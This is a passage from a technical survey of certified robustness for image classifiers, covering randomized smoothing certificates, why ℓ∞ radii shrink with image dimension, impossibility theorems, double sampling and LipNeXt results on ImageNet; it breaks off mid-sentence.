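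An exact test is impractical here, because the noisy training set comes from a mixture with one component for every possible sample. But under Gaussian noise, a component's divergence depends only on how many altered images the sample contains. The paper groups the components by that number, j, and averages:

H_β ≤ Σ_j Pr[j altered images in the sample] · H_β(Gaussian, μ = ε√(j + 1)/σ).

Here ε is the ℓ2 limit for each image, and the extra 1 accounts for the test image. The inequality is an equality if an observer could tell from the noisy data which training images were in the sample. Otherwise it overestimates the influence of the attacker's changes.

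In a training set of 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, 2% is 260 images. An earlier method, RAB, adds Gaussian noise to the entire training set. With ε = σ = 1, altering 260 images puts the data √261, or about 16, standard deviations from the original. The new method uses a random sample of 100 images, which contains two altered ones on average, so the distance is √3, or about 1.7. In the paper's experiments, RAB certified essentially nothing beyond 0.5% altered images, while the new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%.

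Most of that gain comes from sampling fewer training images, not from a better way to add coordinates. If the attacker's limit is in ℓ∞, the bound again depends on the number of coordinates, because the change to each image can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, or 28ε for a handwritten digit. The method also takes a lot of computation, requiring 10,000 networks for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Grouping outcomes of discrete noise

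Discrete noise allows an exact calculation without a grid. With the noise Lee and colleagues use, each coordinate keeps its value with probability s and otherwise takes one of the 256 grey levels at random. If an attacker changes k coordinates, those coordinates have 256^k possible combinations of noisy values, far too many to list. But the Neyman–Pearson test depends only on each outcome's likelihood ratio, and many outcomes share the same ratio.

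At each changed coordinate, the noisy value can match the altered value, which multiplies the ratio q/p by some factor ρ, match the original value, which divides the ratio by ρ, or match neither, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio for the whole image is therefore ρ^D, where D is the number of matches with the altered image minus the number of matches with the original. D runs from −k to k, so the outcomes fall into 2k + 1 groups.

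The certificate follows from the groups in three steps:

1. Calculate the probability of each group under the original image and under the altered one.
2. Assign groups to the rival label in order of decreasing ratio until their total probability under the original image reaches p_B, splitting the last group if necessary.
3. Add up the probabilities of the assigned groups under the altered image. This is the rival's highest possible probability.

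With s = 0.03, a changed coordinate matches the altered value with probability 0.034 on the altered image and 0.004 on the original, so ρ is 8.9. For votes of 0.9 and 0.1, the exact calculation uses only 35 groups and certifies arbitrary changes to 17 coordinates. Adding total variations certifies 13, and adding KL divergences certifies 7.

The time needed to compute the groups did depend on image size in earlier algorithms. Lee and colleagues sorted outcomes by their distance from each of the two images and counted the outcomes in every group. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* gives a running time on the order of d³ + m²d² for this approach when extended to samples of m training images. The d³ term alone is about 3 × 10¹⁰ for CIFAR-10 and 3 × 10¹⁵ for ImageNet, which is larger by a factor of 49³, or nearly 118,000.

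Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, recognized that the number of groups grows only linearly with the number of changed coordinates. The 2026 framework adds a closed formula for the probabilities. D behaves like a random walk of k steps, each going up, down or nowhere, so its distribution follows from counting the steps of each kind. The unchanged coordinates don't affect the calculation, so the running time depends on how many coordinates the attacker may change, not on how many the image has.

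## Limits that no way of combining removes

The exact test loses nothing when it combines the coordinates, but its ℓ∞ radius still falls from 1.47 grey levels on CIFAR-10 to 0.21 on ImageNet, with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. This remaining decline must come from the information about the classifier that the certificate uses, or from the classifier itself.

### Three meanings of "loose"

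A certified radius can be small because the proof combines the coordinates badly. The exact test removes this slack.

The radius can also be small because the certificate uses only the label probabilities. It must then hold for the most fragile base classifier that could have produced those probabilities, and the real one may be far more robust. The smoothed classifier may also be fragile itself, with an adversarial image just outside the certified radius. In that case the certificate is accurate, and no proof can extend the radius past that image.

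The central-strip classifier that Cohen and colleagues describe shows how far missing information can reduce the certified radius below the true one. Set σ = 1 and let the base classifier return the rival label between −0.668 and 0.668, and the winner everywhere else. At the centre, the winner gets 50.4% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.01. The winner's share only increases away from the centre, reaching 68% at a distance of 1, so the label never changes. Widening the strip towards 0.6745 on each side shrinks the certified radius towards zero.

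Under an ℓ∞ attack, the same kind of gap grows with dimension. Suppose a base classifier uses a single coordinate, whose value is 0.82, and returns "bright" if the noisy value exceeds 0.5. At σ = 0.25 it returns "bright" 90% of the time. To change the label, an attacker has to lower that coordinate by 0.32, or 82 grey levels, whatever the size of the image. A classifier that compares the average of all coordinates with a threshold can produce the same votes, but its label for an ImageNet picture changes when every coordinate shifts by just 0.21 grey levels. The votes don't determine the boundary's orientation, so a certificate computed from them alone has to hold for the second classifier too. It therefore understates the first classifier's ℓ∞ radius by a factor of √d, which is 388 on ImageNet.

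Every classifier is unavoidably fragile to some degree. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images of a given size. With 8-bit colour, their theorem implies that fewer than half of the images in any interesting class keep their label under every ℓ2 change of length 2.1 at 32 by 32 pixels, or 4.7 at 224 by 224. As the colour scale becomes finer, both limits approach 1.67.

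These limits have little bearing on photographs, because almost all possible images look like static. They also do not usefully constrain ℓ∞ robustness, since for that norm the theorem allows changes as large as the full range from black to white. For any d, the single-coordinate classifier has an ℓ∞ robustness radius of at least 0.25 on half of all possible images, because the coordinate it uses is at least that far from the threshold. The decline of the certified ℓ∞ radius with dimension is therefore a limit on certificates and does not show that every classifier becomes more fragile.

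### Why the noise must grow

Blum and colleagues ask what noise would certify every base classifier. They assume the noise distribution is the same for every image and the label must be safe whenever the winner leads by more than some gap G. For votes of 0.9 and 0.1, G is 0.8.

From these premises they prove that no permitted perturbation may shift the noise distribution by more than G in total variation, so the noise must look nearly the same after every permitted shift. If a perturbation shifted it further, some region S would have a probability more than G higher on the original image than on the perturbed one. With a base classifier that picks its label at random, favouring the winner inside S and the rival outside, the winner could then lead by slightly more than G on the original image and fall behind on the perturbed one, which would contradict the premises.

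For an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the consequence for the noise follows in three steps.

1. Take a perturbation that changes every coordinate by +ε or −ε. Its ℓ2 length is ε√d. If the noise had a much shorter component in that direction, an observer could detect the shift from that component alone.
2. At least d/2 perturbations of this kind are perpendicular to each other. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared components of the noise in these directions add up to at most its squared length.
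3. The expected squared length is therefore of order d × ε²d, or ε²d per coordinate.

For a general ℓp limit with p of at least 2, the theorem is

expected squared length of the noise ≥ ε²·d^(2−2/p)·(1 − G)/(800G²).

A designer cannot put most of this noise into a few unimportant pixels. Blum and colleagues prove this by removing the noisiest coordinate and applying the argument to the rest, where the noise must still hide every shift. Repeating this until 1% of the coordinates remain shows that the variance has to grow as d^(1−2/p) in 99% of all coordinates.

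Their further conclusion that noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates has to be heavy-tailed when p exceeds 2 does not follow, because their inequality constrains the tail at only one distance. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d, which is not heavy-tailed, meets all the premises of the theorem for an ℓ∞ attacker.

### Independent coordinates

Kumar and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. They then need only one bad base classifier, for which they use a half-space. The argument for two labels and a winner with 90% of the votes is as follows.

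1. Let the base classifier average the noise over all coordinates and return the winner if the average is below a threshold. The average has a standard deviation of σ/√d.
2. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, a threshold that gives the winner 90% of the votes is at most 3σ/√d.
3. The attacker adds ε to every coordinate, which raises the average by ε.
4. Once ε exceeds the threshold by more than σ/√d, Cantelli's inequality puts the winner's probability below one half.

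Therefore, no certificate based only on these votes can exceed an ℓ∞ radius of 4σ/√d. For an ℓp attacker, the limit is 4σ/d^(1/2−1/p), with the same exponent as the Gaussian certificate. If the noise distribution stays fixed while d grows, the central limit theorem makes the average nearly Gaussian, and the constant falls from 4 to 1.28. Gaussian noise achieves that radius, so no other independent noise with the same standard deviation can give a larger one as d goes to infinity.

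Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper bound for generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace noise. This bound matches the Gaussian certificate up to a constant factor. For noise that is uniform in each coordinate, their bound declines faster, as 1/d^(1−1/p), which agrees with the growth law for q = 1.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hayes had earlier found a similar limit for noise made by shifting and stretching one basic shape, but that this bound is loose because it uses KL divergence. A large KL divergence does not prove that any label changes. Yang and colleagues later generalized the result of Kumar and colleagues.

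Making the coordinates dependent helps little, at least for very small shifts. Suppose the noise has a smooth density and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Khintchine's inequality, which concerns sums with random signs, implies that for some pattern of +ε and −ε changes, the total variation starts to grow at a rate of at least 0.2ε√d/σ. Under Gaussian noise the rate is 0.4ε√d/σ, so no dependence between coordinates can lower it by more than a factor of two.

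Another proof assumes symmetry instead of independence. *Completing the Picture* (2021), by Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, covers noise whose density depends only on distance from the origin. For this noise, the ℓ∞ radius is at most 5/d times the length that the noise rarely exceeds. If each coordinate has a fixed standard deviation σ, that length is about σ√d, so the radius is at most about 5σ/√d.

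The table compares these limits for an attacker who may change every coordinate by 8/255. It gives the smallest standard deviation per coordinate that each proof allows, for votes of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Noise | Proof | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Blum and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| Spherically symmetric | Wu and colleagues | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| Independent, identically distributed | half-space argument | 0.43 | 3.0 |
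| Gaussian, exact requirement | Cohen and colleagues | 1.36 | 9.5 |

The values in every row grow sevenfold between the datasets, but the constants differ widely. The theorem for arbitrary noise establishes little beyond the growth rate. On its own, it would allow a certificate for 8/255 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, a common noise level. Assuming independence raises the required noise level to three times the full range from black to white.

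### The largest noise value

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* measures noise by the expected size of its largest coordinate. It requires the Rényi divergence to stay below a fixed multiple of α at every order α above 1, and proves a lower bound on the noise needed to meet this requirement. Gaussian noise exceeds the bound by a factor of at most order √(log d), for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers. √(log d) is only 22% larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

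For an ℓ∞ attacker, the paper also considers the exponential mechanism, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ). Its noise exceeds the lower limit by a factor of order √d, although the mechanism seems a natural match for the norm. The largest coordinate of this noise averages dλ, whereas Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation that grows only as √d.

The theorem's premise is stricter than necessary for a stable label. Uniform noise fails it because any shift makes the Rényi divergence infinite, yet uniform noise still certifies small perturbations. The theorem therefore limits certificates that use Rényi divergence and is less informative about the exact test.

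All of these proofs use the same noise for every image. Súkeník (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, finds that adapting the noise level σ to each image also works less well in high dimension, because σ may change only slowly between neighbouring images. If σ differs by a small fraction s between the original and the perturbed image, each coordinate adds about s² to the KL sum, even if the mean does not shift. The sum reaches the budget of 0.511 when σ differs by 1.3% on CIFAR-10, or by 0.18% on ImageNet.

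### Does the ℓ2 radius also fall?

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The exact Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not contain d. Both statements can be true because they hold different quantities fixed.

Xia and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Completing the Picture*, which covers any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Apart from a tiny correction, it says

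r < (5/√d)·ℓ,

where ℓ is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a share p_A of the noise.

The factor 1/√d comes from geometry. A noise vector of length ℓ has a component of about ℓ/√d in a typical direction, and only that component can mask a perturbation in the same direction. The component exceeds 5ℓ/√d in fewer than one direction in a million, so there must be some direction in which the noise almost always stays within that distance. If a classifier's decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction, an attacker can change its label.

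For Gaussian noise, the total length ℓ is about σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d factor. At p_A = 0.9, the limit is 5.08σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.01σ on ImageNet. The limit falls as 1/√d only if ℓ stays fixed as d grows. Wu and colleagues fix ℓ in a plot by setting σ = 1/√d, and Xia and colleagues do the same. With this σ, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4.6 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on ImageNet.

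The next table gives the exact Gaussian radii under three choices, starting from σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with votes of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Held fixed | σ on ImageNet | ℓ2 radius, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius, ImageNet | ℓ∞ radius, CIFAR-10 (grey levels) | ℓ∞ radius, ImageNet (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per coordinate, σ | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Total noise length, σ√d | 0.036 | 0.32 | 0.046 | 1.47 | 0.030 |
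| ℓ∞ radius | 1.75 | 0.32 | 2.24 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Practitioners usually compare datasets at the same σ, so the first row describes their results. In that setting the ℓ2 radius does not fall. The theorem of Blum and colleagues agrees: at p = 2 it requires a squared noise length proportional to d, which a constant σ per coordinate provides. (Whether photographs remain recognizable at the noise level in the last row is an empirical question.)

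The same choice explains why Kumar and colleagues find that the certified radius falls as 1/d in every ℓp norm when the noise is uniform in an ℓ1 ball. If the ball has radius b and one input coordinate moves by t, the noise distributions before and after the move overlap by (1 − t/2b)^d. When the top two classes get 0.9 and 0.1 of the votes, the label can change at t ≈ 1.02b/d. The standard deviation of each noise coordinate is about 1.41b/d, which also falls as 1/d, so this one-coordinate attack limits the radius to about 0.72 standard deviations at every d.

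### Certificates that use gradients

The impossibility proofs are all based on the worst base classifier among those that match the votes. Measuring anything else about the classifier rules out some of these and may enlarge the certified radius.

One candidate is the gradient of the smoothed score, which measures how fast the winning class's probability changes with the image. Ettedgui and colleagues report that Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) and Levine and colleagues (2021) obtained larger radii from first- or second-order information of this kind.

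For Gaussian noise at p_A = 0.9, the standard radius of 1.28σ is determined by a half-space whose gradient has length 0.18/σ, the largest that these votes allow. A measured gradient of zero rules out this half-space. The worst remaining classifier has a rival region on each side of the image, each with 5% of the votes and a boundary 1.64σ away, so the radius rises by at most 28%. The gain is larger when the vote is close. At p_A = 0.6, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.25σ to 0.68σ.

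None of this changes the growth with d. The two rival regions can lie along the direction in which all coordinates change together, so with a zero gradient the ℓ∞ radius is 1.64σ/√d at p_A = 0.9.

Gradients also take many samples to measure. Directly averaging over 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture estimates the full gradient with an error of about 0.39/σ, more than twice the largest possible gradient. On CIFAR-10 the error is 0.055/σ. Estimating only the gradient's length takes fewer samples but does not give its direction.

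Higher derivatives hold more information. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, Mohapatra and colleagues showed that all the derivatives at one image would in theory determine the entire smoothed classifier. This is impractical because there are too many derivatives, with 4.7 million distinct second derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image and 11 billion for an ImageNet image.

### A second noise distribution

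*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) collects votes under two noise distributions instead of one, to counter the decline of the ℓ∞ radius.

An idealized base classifier shows why a second vote can help. It returns the winner for every noisy copy within a certain distance of the original image and the rival for every copy farther away. If 90% of the copies fall within that distance, the majority label stays the same under any ℓ2 change below 10.1σ on CIFAR-10 and 26.5σ on ImageNet, although a 90% vote share certifies only 1.28σ. The true radius grows as d^(1/4) because a perturbation is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so it hardly changes their length.

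A second vote that discards the noisy copies outside the ball distinguishes the two classifiers. The winner receives every vote, whereas a half-space classifier would still give it about 90%, because discarding the longest noise vectors barely affects any single direction. If the winner's probability in the second vote is exactly 1, the rival region must lie outside the ball, and the larger radius is certain.

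The paper proves growth proportional to √d, assuming the base classifier is reliable on noisy copies within a certain distance. This growth requires noise whose length varies more than that of Gaussian noise. For example, if the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the same average, the ball classifier withstands an ℓ2 change of about 0.60σ√d. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.60σ, which does not shrink with d.

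Finite sampling removes much of this gain. Even if all 100,000 copies in the second vote receive the winning label, the lower confidence bound on that label's probability is 0.99993. The classifier could still assign another label throughout a half-space with the remaining probability of 0.00007, whose boundary is 3.8σ away for Gaussian noise. The certified radius cannot exceed that distance at any d, and the number of samples needed to increase the distance grows rapidly. A wider second distribution would produce more samples in this half-space, but the base classifier would then have to recognize noisier images.

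The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names double sampling as the only approach so far with a proof that it could overcome the dimension problem. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) test two broader families of noise with one and with two votes. For one family, they derive the radius from a single vote and find that it approaches the ordinary Gaussian formula as d grows, so without the second vote, any gain from changing the shape of this noise disappears in high dimensions.

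### Many noise distributions

Ettedgui and colleagues separate the noise used to make the prediction from the noise used to gather information about the base classifier. The smoothed classifier stays the same, so extra measurements cannot lower its accuracy. Adding a distribution can only shrink the set of base classifiers consistent with the measurements, so the certificate cannot get weaker.

The first calculation shows how far a certificate based on a single vote can fall below the winner's true probability. The noise is uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius R, and the rival region is a cone with its tip at the image. As the cone narrows, the winner's true probability after a perturbation approaches 1. But the single-vote certificate must count every point outside the original ball as the rival's. For a perturbation of length 0.05R, it guarantees a probability of 0.48 in 784 dimensions, 0.17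 in 3,072, and essentially zero in 150,528.

This gap grows with d because R stays fixed, as in the ℓ2 comparison above. If R instead grows as √d, keeping the noise per coordinate constant, the gap for a given ℓ2 perturbation stays nearly the same. Extra votes can still help at any dimension, but this example is not evidence that the ℓ2 problem worsens with resolution.

A test on CIFAR-10 suggests that single-vote certificates can often be improved. Ettedgui and colleagues slightly increased the noise radius, by 0.05, for three networks trained with uniform noise. If a single-vote certificate is optimal at an image, the winning class's probability must fall as the noise radius grows. It rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The test shows that a better certificate exists for those images, but it does not measure how much larger the certified radius would be.

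In theory, with enough distributions, the certificate can approach the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof divides the input space into cells, measures the base classifier's votes in each one, and lets the cells shrink. But cutting each coordinate's range just once gives 2^3,072 cells for a CIFAR-10 image, a number with 925 digits.

Prior knowledge of the boundary can make the certificate much easier to compute. If the rival region is known to be a cone with its tip at the image, votes under two concentric noise distributions determine the cone's angle, and therefore the exact certificate. A neural network's boundary is not guaranteed to have such a shape, so the method must search for the worst classifier that matches all the votes. If the noise is Gaussian, this search needs sampling in only two dimensions, whatever the image size. Fitting the worst classifier is still a hard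 optimization problem, and Ettedgui and colleagues leave a working implementation to future research.

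## Whether higher-resolution images tolerate more noise

Keeping the ℓ∞ radius constant between 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels takes seven times as much noise if the votes stay the same. How much higher dimension hurts robustness in practice therefore depends on whether larger images can tolerate that much noise.

### The averaging argument

Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius that doesn't depend on d could look like a weakness at high resolution, because an ℓ2 change of fixed length alters each pixel less when there are more pixels. They answer that larger images can tolerate more noise. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize in the larger version but hard to make out in the smaller one.

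Their proof starts from a smoothed classifier that works on small images with noise σ. It builds a classifier for images with twice the width and height:

1. Add noise with standard deviation 2σ to every colour value of the large image.
2. Replace each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average.
3. Give the result to the base classifier for small images.

Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, from 2σ to σ. The base classifier therefore receives the small image with its usual noise, and the label probabilities don't change. The certified ℓ2 radius doubles because it is proportional to the standard deviation of the added noise.

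With blocks of m by m pixels, the dimension d grows by a factor of m² and the tolerable noise σ by a factor of m, so σ can grow as √d while the top-class probability stays the same. The ℓ∞ radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, then stays constant, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The KL sum for an ℓ∞ attacker also stays constant, because d and σ² grow in proportion.

The ℓ∞ result doesn't depend on smoothing. If no colour value in the large image changes by more than ε, no block average does either. Any ℓ∞ guarantee for small images therefore carries over to a classifier that first shrinks its input by averaging blocks. The impossibility theorems are consistent with this, since they imply only that the noise has to grow.

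Up to a point, a larger majority of votes can increase the certified radius without stronger noise. Suppose the base classifier has a linear boundary and gives the winning label 90% of the votes. If the image doubles in width and height and σ stays the same, averaging over pixels halves the noise that reaches the classifier, and the winner's share rises to 99.5%. The ℓ2 radius then doubles from 1.28σ to 2.56σ, which keeps the ℓ∞ radius constant. But even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified ℓ2 radius is at most 3.8σ, about three times the original. Keeping the ℓ∞ radius constant from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels requires an ℓ2 radius seven times as large, so σ has to rise as well.

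### What the extra pixels must contain

The argument assumes that the small image already shows enough to identify the label, so the extra pixels in a larger image mostly repeat the same information. In the next example, the extra pixels add new information.

Suppose two classes of 32 by 32 images differ only in a square mark of 6 by 6 pixels, which is 16 grey levels darker in one class. The ℓ2 distance between the classes is 0.65, and the best classifier puts its boundary halfway, 0.33 from each. At σ = 0.25, it classifies 90% of noisy copies correctly. If the images are enlarged to seven times the width and height, the mark covers 42 by 42 pixels and the boundary is 2.28 from each class, so the best classifier still gets 90% right at σ = 1.75.

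Now suppose the classes in the larger picture differ only in a mark covering 6 by 6 of its 224 by 224 pixels. The boundary is again 0.33 away. At σ = 1.75 the best classifier gets 57% of noisy copies right, barely better than guessing, and the noise must fall to σ = 0.25 to bring it back to 90%. Shrinking the picture first would not help, because the mark would be smaller than one pixel. The tolerable noise depends on how many pixels differ between the classes, and a larger image doesn't necessarily have more of them.

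### Shrunken and enlarged CIFAR-10 images

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument by shrinking CIFAR-10 images to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels. They added noise after shrinking and trained a separate 110-layer network for each size and noise level. They enlarged every noisy image to 32 by 32 before classification by repeating pixels, so all the networks had the same number of parameters. They certified 500 test images.

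At σ = 0.12, certified radii rose with resolution, even for ℓp norms with p above 2. For these norms, the formula gives smaller radii at higher resolution if the votes stay the same, but the votes became clear enough on larger images to outweigh the factor of d^(1/2−1/p).

A more direct measure of tolerance is the noise level at which a smoothed classifier can no longer certify the correct label for the median test image. Kumar and colleagues report this level, and the table adds it for ImageNet using the accuracies Cohen and colleagues measured (57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1).

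| Images | Classes | Highest σ that worked | Next σ tested, which failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 by 8 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 by 16 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, the highest workable noise level doubled each time the image width and height doubled, which is consistent with growth proportional to √d. The noise levels tested were a factor of two apart, so the true tolerance could have grown by anywhere from 2 to 8 times between 8 by 8 and 32 by 32 pixels, where √d growth would give 4 times. If the growth had continued to 224 by 224 pixels, ImageNet classifiers would have worked at σ = 3.5, but they failed at σ = 1.

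Blum and colleagues instead enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64. They raised σ in proportion to √d, using 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. They also trained the network on adversarial perturbations, scaling their ℓ2 length in the same way so that it always matched an ℓ∞ change of 2/255. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for the three sizes.

They take this as support for an ℓ∞ radius proportional to σ/√d. The experiment is a fairly easy test of noise tolerance, though, because enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail, so a network only has to learn to average the copies. The similar curves show that ordinary training can find a way to do this, at least for a doubling in width. The curves can't show whether the extra pixels in a real higher-resolution photograph are equally redundant.

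Shrinking a CIFAR-10 photograph to 8 by 8 pixels removes most of its detail, so the larger versions in Kumar and colleagues' experiment had more information as well as more pixels. This may be why the ℓ∞ radii rose with resolution, when averaging alone would have kept them constant.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues call the resized images "an artificial scenario" because people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that low-resolution images can't support. So they also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, taking the ImageNet radii from data published by Cohen and colleagues. The ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet. For p above 2, the certified radius fell almost as fast as the formula predicts for unchanged votes.

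At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier is correct and certified on half of the test images up to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and just under 0.5 on ImageNet, interpolating from Cohen and colleagues' tables. Dividing by √d gives ℓ∞ radii of 1.8 and 0.3 grey levels. The ImageNet ℓ∞ radius is smaller by a factor of nearly six, which would have been seven if the ℓ2 radii had been equal.

There is some sign that the larger images help. At σ = 0.5, accuracy drops from 66% without an attack to 22% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, but only from 57% to 37% on ImageNet. When the ImageNet classifier is right, its votes tend to be clearer, even though it has a hundred times as many labels. The benefit is far too small to offset the factor of √d. For a change of about one grey level in every coordinate, the best certified accuracy in the tables is 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet.

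Resizing images changes their resolution while keeping the task the same. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes the resolution, but also the number of classes and how fine the distinctions between them are. A fall from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet therefore doesn't contradict the averaging argument, and it can't be attributed to the number of pixels alone.

### Current certificates on ImageNet

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides newer figures than those from 2019, for ImageNet classifiers certified without added noise. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input, measured in ℓ2 distance. The highest score's lead over the others therefore sets a minimum distance the input must move before the label can change, and that distance is a certified radius.

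It is hard to keep the limit tight across many layers without making the network too rigid to learn. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector and preserve its length. To combine information from neighbouring positions, it shifts some of the features by one step, which also preserves length. Its largest version has two billion parameters. Unlike a smoothing certificate, LipNeXt's certificate takes a single run of the network and holds with certainty.

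The table lists certified accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 attacks. The third column gives the radius divided by √d, in grey levels. This is both the root-mean-square change per colour value and the ℓ∞ radius that the certificate implies. The conversion assumes the usual 224 by 224 pixels, although Hu and colleagues do not state their image size.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Grey levels per colour value | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
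|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (Cohen and colleagues) | 1 | 0.66 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (Lin and colleagues) | 1 | 0.66 | 56.5% | 34.6% |
| Smoothing with several networks, σ = 0.5 (Lin and colleagues) | 1 | 0.66 | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 0.09 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 1 | 0.66 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

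LipNeXt improved on earlier networks of its kind by about eight percentage points at radius 1. At the smaller radius, it led the best earlier network by half a point, although that network was also trained on images made by a diffusion model. Smoothing still certifies considerably more images at radius 1. Every radius in the table corresponds to less than one grey level per colour value.

Lin and colleagues report higher figures, 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1, for their own method, which certifies an image in 11 seconds instead of two minutes. These figures are not as well supported as the others, because the method replaces the noisy copies with a linear approximation of the network and its confidence bound does not include the error of that approximation. The method also uses a network trained without noise, for which Lin and colleagues report 67% accuracy before any attack.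 When they ran ordinary sampling on a network trained without noise, the smoothed classifier was correct on only 0.4% of images.

Denoised smoothing is a sounder way to avoid training the classifier on noisy images. It runs each noisy copy through a denoiser and gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the usual radius formula still applies. A good denoiser raises the top-class probability at a given σ, or permits a larger σ at the same probability. Hu and colleagues write that two groups used diffusion models as denoisers in 2022 and that this further improved smoothing's performance.

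A diffusion model can exploit more of the redundancy in a high-resolution image than block averaging does. Averaging uses only the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A diffusion model has also learned what edges, textures and objects look like, and can use distant parts of the image to reconstruct a noisy region. It cannot recover a detail that the noise has hidden completely, and if it fills in a plausible replacement, the classifier may return the wrong label.

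### Separating resolution from difficulty

The LipNeXt results cover four datasets, and their radii allow a comparison at almost the same change per colour value, about 0.65 grey levels.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Share of correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32 | 10 | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
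| CIFAR-100 | 32 by 32 | 100 | 0.14 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 by 64 | 200 | 0.28 | 45.5% | 25.9% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 224 by 224 (assumed) | 1,000 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 55% |

Certified accuracy falls by 29 percentage points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The images are the same size, so the fall must come from the number of classes and how they differ. The drop from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet is smaller, even though ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates.

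The values in the last two rows are close, although the images differ in width by a factor of 3.5. This is consistent with larger images tolerating proportionally larger ℓ2 changes, but the networks were not comparable. The ImageNet network had eight times as many parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained it specifically for a radius of 1, which lowered its accuracy without an attack by 16 points.

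One of their experiments varies the number of ImageNet classes. A network with one billion parameters certified 21.1% of images at radius 1 with all 1,000 classes. With 400 randomly selected classes, the same design certified 30.0%. The smaller task also had fewer training images, which would normally lower the result, so the effect of the additional classes may be larger than the 8.9-point difference.

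None of these experiments varies resolution over a wide range while holding a realistic task fixed. A suitable experiment would shrink ImageNet photographs to several sizes between 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels while keeping the same training images and all 1,000 labels. At each size, researchers would train a modern diffusion denoiser and a classifier, then raise σ to find the best certified accuracy for a change of one grey level in every coordinate.

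If the result at 32 by 32 pixels were higher than the 29% that Cohen and colleagues certified at full size, current full-size classifiers would be failing to use the redundancy in their input, and shrinking the image first would improve the certificate. If it were lower, the detail in the larger photographs would help more than the additional dimensions hurt, and the difference from CIFAR-10 would come from the difficulty of the task.

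## Adding noise in fewer dimensions or unequal amounts

If many coordinates of a large image are redundant, a designer can shrink the sum itself. When coordinate i receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_i, the KL sum is

δ₁²/2σ₁² + δ₂²/2σ₂² + … + δ_d²/2σ_d².

A coordinate with four times the noise adds a sixteenth as much for the same shift. A coordinate that the classifier never sees adds nothing, as if its noise were infinite. The exact certificate has the same form, because dividing each coordinate by its own σ_i turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise. With two labels, the prediction is safe as long as

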